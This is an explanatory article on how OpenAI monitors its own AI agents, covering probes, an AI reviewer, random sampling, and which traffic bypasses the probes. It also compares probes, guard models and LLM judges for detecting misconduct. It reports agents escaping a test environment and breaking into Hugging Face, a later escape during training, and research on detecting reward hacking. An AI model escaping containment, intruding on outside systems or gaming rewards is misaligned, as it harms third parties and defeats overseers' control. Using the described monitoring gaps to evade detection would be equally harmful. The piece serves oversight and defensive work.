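OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own AI agents after July 2026, when agents escaped a test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system described in a 29 October post starts with activation probes that OpenAI has tuned to catch as many suspicious cases as possible. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs the cases that the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

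OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that the company is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample can reveal a pattern of missed cases, but it will probably not include any particular one. Each missed case has a 5% chance of entering the sample, so if the probes miss 59 cases, there is a 95% chance that at least one does.

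Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors detected a real escape in September within 15 minutes. In a replay of the July incident, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

These results provide little evidence about the probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the AI reviewer. The September escape happened during training, so the reviewer may have caught it without a probe. The term "lightweight classifiers" suggests that OpenAI trained the probes, but it could also describe difference-of-means probes.

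*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. Goodfire says it built probes to detect this behaviour in real time. Those probes could be trained or training-free, so the claim doesn't settle whether simple averages would be enough. Reward hacking is also the monitored model's own behaviour, whereas the ICS compliance tests mostly use texts about someone else's conduct.

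### Matching the detector to the job

A training-free probe suits a company that monitors its own model at high volume, has labelled cases in the same format as the records it monitors, and sends flagged records to a reviewer. It is also useful for sorting a backlog so that staff read the riskiest records first. If the company has the software to train a small probe on the same activations, that is also worth trying, because training takes little computation and usually gives equal or better accuracy. The main advantages of the training-free version are that it has fewer settings to choose and is easy to rebuild whenever the model changes.

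A guard model is the better starting point for a company with no labelled cases, or for an outside auditor who has only transcripts. Guards with a fixed list of harms suit general safety screening. A guard that accepts custom rules is a better fit for company policies, provided its verdicts change when someone reverses a rule. If the company has labels but no access to activations, a bag-of-words model needs even less compute than a guard and may rank cases like the labelled ones just as well.

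An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning is worth its cost when rules contain limits and exceptions, change often, or lead to serious decisions about individual cases. At a few thousand records a day, a company can often afford to send every record to the judge and skip the probe.
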